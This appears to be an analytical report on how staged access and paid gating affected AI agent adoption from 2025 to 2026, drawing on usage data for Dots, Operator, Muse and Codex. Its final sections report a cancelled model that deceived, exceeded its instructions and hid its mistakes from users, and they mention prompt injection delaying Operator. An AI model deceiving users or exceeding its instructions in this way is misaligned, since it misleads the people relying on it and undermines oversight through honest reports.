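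Browser Use and OpenClaw are free software, but most people connect them to a model hosted by a company, which charges for tokens and can close their accounts. Open-weight models, which their makers publish for download, avoid that dependence. ByteDance released one for computer use, UI-TARS, in January 2025, the same month as Operator. Microsoft released Fara-7B, which is small enough to run on some personal computers, that November. However, setting up an open-weight model takes skill and suitable hardware, so these models were not close substitutes for most ChatGPT subscribers.

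Meta's Muse was a much closer substitute for Dots. The full title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent "Built for Everyone", but at launch, on 8 September 2026, it was available only to adults in the United States. They could message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). When OpenAI restricted Dots to expensive plans three weeks later, American adults who did not want to pay $100 a month could already use a personal agent for free.

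Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people and charge heavy users who want the most advanced models or more tokens (Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). OpenAI is moving toward the same arrangement, but it released Dots first to the customers who paid most and then to those who paid less.

### When a substitute makes up for a gate

Suppose a gate keeps an agent from a million subscribers, 5% of whom (50,000 people) would otherwise use it every week. If 80% of those people use another company's agent while they wait, the gate lowers the number of people using agents by 10,000. If only 20% do, the reduction is 40,000.

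A gate reduces the number of people using agents by *N* × *u* × (1 − *d*), where *N* is the number of people shut out, *u* is the share who would have used the agent and *d* is the share of those who turn to a substitute. Competition economists call *d* a diversion ratio and use it to judge how closely two products compete. With perfect substitutes, *d* is 1 and the gate only moves customers from one company to another. A gate on a product that is clearly better than its rivals has more effect, because more people would wait for it or do without.

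Announcing a restricted agent might even increase the use of agents. Someone who reads about Operator and finds that it costs $200 a month may look for a cheaper agent and start using one they would not otherwise have heard of.

Nobody has published a diversion ratio for these products, but reviewers give some idea of how close the substitutes for Dots were. Shipper found that a Dot had become the main way to use ChatGPT, but had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages. He advised most readers to wait a week or two. People already committed to Muse, Grok Bot or Instinct, a start-up's messaging agent, would probably gain little by switching unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex heavily. This suggests that *d* is high for personal tasks.

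Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, was more impressed. Newton's dot turned down a radio request that clashed with other plans, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the office lease. Newton estimated that it did about two hours of work in return for 15 minutes of effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. For people who wanted this kind of office work done, Muse may have been a poor substitute, and the limits on access to Dots would have mattered more.

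The effect also depends on where people live. Muse launched only in the United States, so Europeans whom OpenAI shut out of Dots on the Pro plan had fewer close substitutes than Americans on the Plus plan did.

### How many people used agents

| Agent | Who had access | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Paying subscribers | 4 million a week | Around its launch in July 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Paying subscribers | Under 1 million a week | Within months |
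| Comet | Everyone, free | 2.8 million a week | March 2026 |
| Codex | ChatGPT users, within limits | 5 million a week | End of May 2026 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work together | Varied by app and plan | 10 million a week | July 2026 |
| Muse | Adults in the United States, free | Over 4 million a week | About the start of October 2026 |
| Grok Bot | Paying users counted | 800,000 a week | October 2026 |

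These figures are hard to compare. Comet's users include people who only browse with it, and many Codex users write software with it and may never ask it to operate a screen. Some people also appear in more than one row. Still, many more people were using agents in 2026 than in 2025, while companies were still restricting access to some agents.

ChatGPT agent is the most useful case because there are usage figures from after OpenAI widened access. The Information reported that the agent had 4 million users at its peak, about 11% of the 35 million paying subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. The number then fell below a million. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, users did not know what the agent was for or that it existed, and its speed, reliability and security put people off. OpenAI began to favour specialised agents, such as one that researches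 products for shoppers.

At the peak, about 89% of the paying users with access to the agent did not use it in a given week, and later about 97% did not. Limits on who could use the agent cannot explain this, since OpenAI had already given these users access.

OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, but it did not offer the agent to free users. If the goal covered all of the around 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week that summer, it meant 70 million people, twice the number who were paying. OpenAI could not have reached that many without including free users, however good the agent was.

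If free users had used the agent at the rate subscribers eventually did, about 3% in a week, roughly 19 million of the 665 million free users would have used it, making ChatGPT agent by far the most popular agent of 2025. That estimate is probably much too high, because people who pay for ChatGPT are more enthusiastic about it than those who don't, and fewer free users would have had a task worth giving the agent.

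Research on Perplexity's Comet browser also suggests that later users are less active. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet and its built-in agent. Earlier adopters were more likely to use the agent, as were people in richer countries and those in fields such as technology, finance and marketing. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional tasks 30% and educational tasks 16%. Several of the researchers worked for Perplexity, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how much less active its newer users are.

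Codex grew quickly in the summer of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that it passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May and 6 million on 12 July, then reached about 8 million by mid-July. Together with ChatGPT Work, it had 10 million by 21 July. These are OpenAI's own counts. Overall use of the company's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, the model that runs ChatGPT Work.

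That surge came just after OpenAI made ChatGPT Work available on all plans through the desktop app, so easier access may have contributed. But the new model and the new product arrived at the same time, and each could have attracted people by itself.

### Whether reliability, cost or trust mattered more

Muse had over 4 million weekly users within weeks of its launch, about as many as ChatGPT agent had at its peak. More than 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By late October, more than 10 million people had used Muse, and about a quarter of those who had set it up were using it daily, Сизов reported, citing Mark Zuckerberg's remarks to analysts.

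In 2025, the agents' shortcomings probably limited their use more than access restrictions did, at least among people who already paid for an AI subscription. ChatGPT agent was available at no further charge to 35 million potential users, but most of those who tried it stopped using it. Muse seems to have kept more of its users, though it came out 14 months later, when models were far better at this kind of work. A free agent in WhatsApp still reaches people more easily than one that requires a subscription.

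By late 2026, cost had become a bigger obstacle. Grok Bot's customers were using up their allowance early, a sign that people wanted to use the agent. Forlini questioned whether the industry has enough computing power to provide personal agents on the schedule it is betting on. Anthropic has signed purchase agreements worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and still lists failure to obtain more as a major risk to its business.

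When computing power is scarce, opening an agent to more people may not increase the amount of work agents do. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 10 million tasks a day. It can give 500,000 subscribers 20 tasks each, or 5 million subscribers two each. Limiting access in this situation reduces the number of users but not total use, so it mostly determines who gets the computing power.

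Distrust has also kept some people from using agents, especially at work. Security researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser within days of its release in October 2025, and the research firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro. An employer that follows this advice blocks all its staff, even those with a $200 subscription. Such a ban can last much longer than a developer's waitlist, and the developer cannot lift it.

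Muse's users appear less worried. Zuckerberg said that connecting Muse to email and calendars was among its most popular uses. More than a quarter of engaged users who bought things through Muse spent over $200 per purchase on average. Plaid, which links bank accounts to payment apps, told Meta it had not seen such activity on any other service. Meta had promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), which may have reassured some users. These figures show that millions of people were willing to trust an agent, but they give little indication of how many were not, because they exclude everyone who distrusted Meta too much to sign up.

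### What agents are allowed to do

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant, and to hand control to the user for logins and payment details. Ortiz reported that by December 2026, a dot could sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. In the United States, it could also make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet with the user's approval. According to Keverenge, OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses soon and is working on having them help during live meetings.

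These changes took just over 22 months, and restrictions on who could use an agent do not seem to have slowed them much. The limits on banking and passwords applied to every Operator user, including those on the most expensive plan. OpenAI could have relaxed these limits and widened access independently of each other.

OpenAI introduces some abilities in stages. Pro subscribers in the United States could text a dot first, and Wallet purchases remain limited to that country. Staging delays an ability for most users, but the first users may get it sooner than if OpenAI had to release it to everyone at once. A company that can try unattended work on a fraction of its subscribers has less to lose if it goes badly, so staging could just as well speed up the growth in what agents are allowed to do.

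Muse is a partial comparison because Meta let it browse, fill out forms and negotiate from the first day, and made it available to every American adult. If staging held powers back considerably, Muse should have been able to do much more than Dots at launch. The reviewers who compared them reported no such gap, but this is weak evidence because each company designed its agent knowing what the others were offering.

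### The missing comparison

The effect of staging on total use is unknown because nobody released the same agent both with and without access restrictions and compared how many people used agents. Growth in use during a staged release doesn't show whether staging slowed the spread of agents, because use might have grown faster with open access.

It is also unclear what the companies would have done if they had not restricted access. If OpenAI would otherwise have given Dots to everyone in September, the paid tier delayed access for Plus subscribers by 64 days. If it would have waited until it could afford to serve them all, the paid tier did not delay Plus subscribers and let Pro subscribers start about two months earlier. OpenAI's statements about computing cost make the second possibility more likely for Dots. There is less evidence for Operator.

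Some staged releases could have provided good evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Dots to a selected group of Plus subscribers. If it had chosen them at random, it could have surveyed them and the subscribers without access about every agent they used, including other companies' agents. The difference between the groups would have shown how much withholding Dots reduced the use of agents overall. OpenAI's own records could not show this, because they would not distinguish a subscriber who gave up waiting and installed OpenClaw from one who did nothing.

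A regional hold allows a rough test of whether staging slowed the spread of agents. From 29 September to 2 December, Pro subscribers in Canada could have a dot but those in Germany could not, and Meta had launched Muse in neither country. A survey in November could have compared how many in each group used any personal agent. The countries differ in other ways, so the result would have been less reliable than that of a random trial, but better than any evidence now available.

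### Agents that companies held back or cancelled

A company can also delay an agent before its first release. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January as a research preview and through its API. On 7 January 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch because of worries about prompt injection (later update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch*, 2024). Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, saying that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

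The length of this delay is uncertain. In November, OpenAI planned to launch Operator in January, and it did so on 23 January, so most of any delay probably came before that plan. The version for developers, however, slipped from January to March.

Operator's test results at launch showed that the extra time had not solved prompt injection. By December 2025 OpenAI was saying that the problem might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). A developer that waits for a complete solution may therefore never release an agent. A shorter delay can still give it time to build better defences, as OpenAI presumably did with Operator's monitor.

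OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

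OpenAI could have offered the model to Pro subscribers as a preview, but a smaller audience is a poor remedy for an agent that misreports what it has done. Such an agent is dangerous to each person who relies on it, and it also makes feedback from a preview unreliable, because users cannot report mistakes that the agent has hidden from them.

The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone, in every tier and region, but it slowed progress only modestly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that model does roughly what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, customers got the improvement two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. That delay is shorter than the wait Plus subscribers had for Dots.

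Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A voluntary cancellation, like a voluntary gate, binds only the company that chooses it. If a competitor had trained a model with the same faults that autumn, OpenAI's decision would not have stopped that company from selling the model as an agent.
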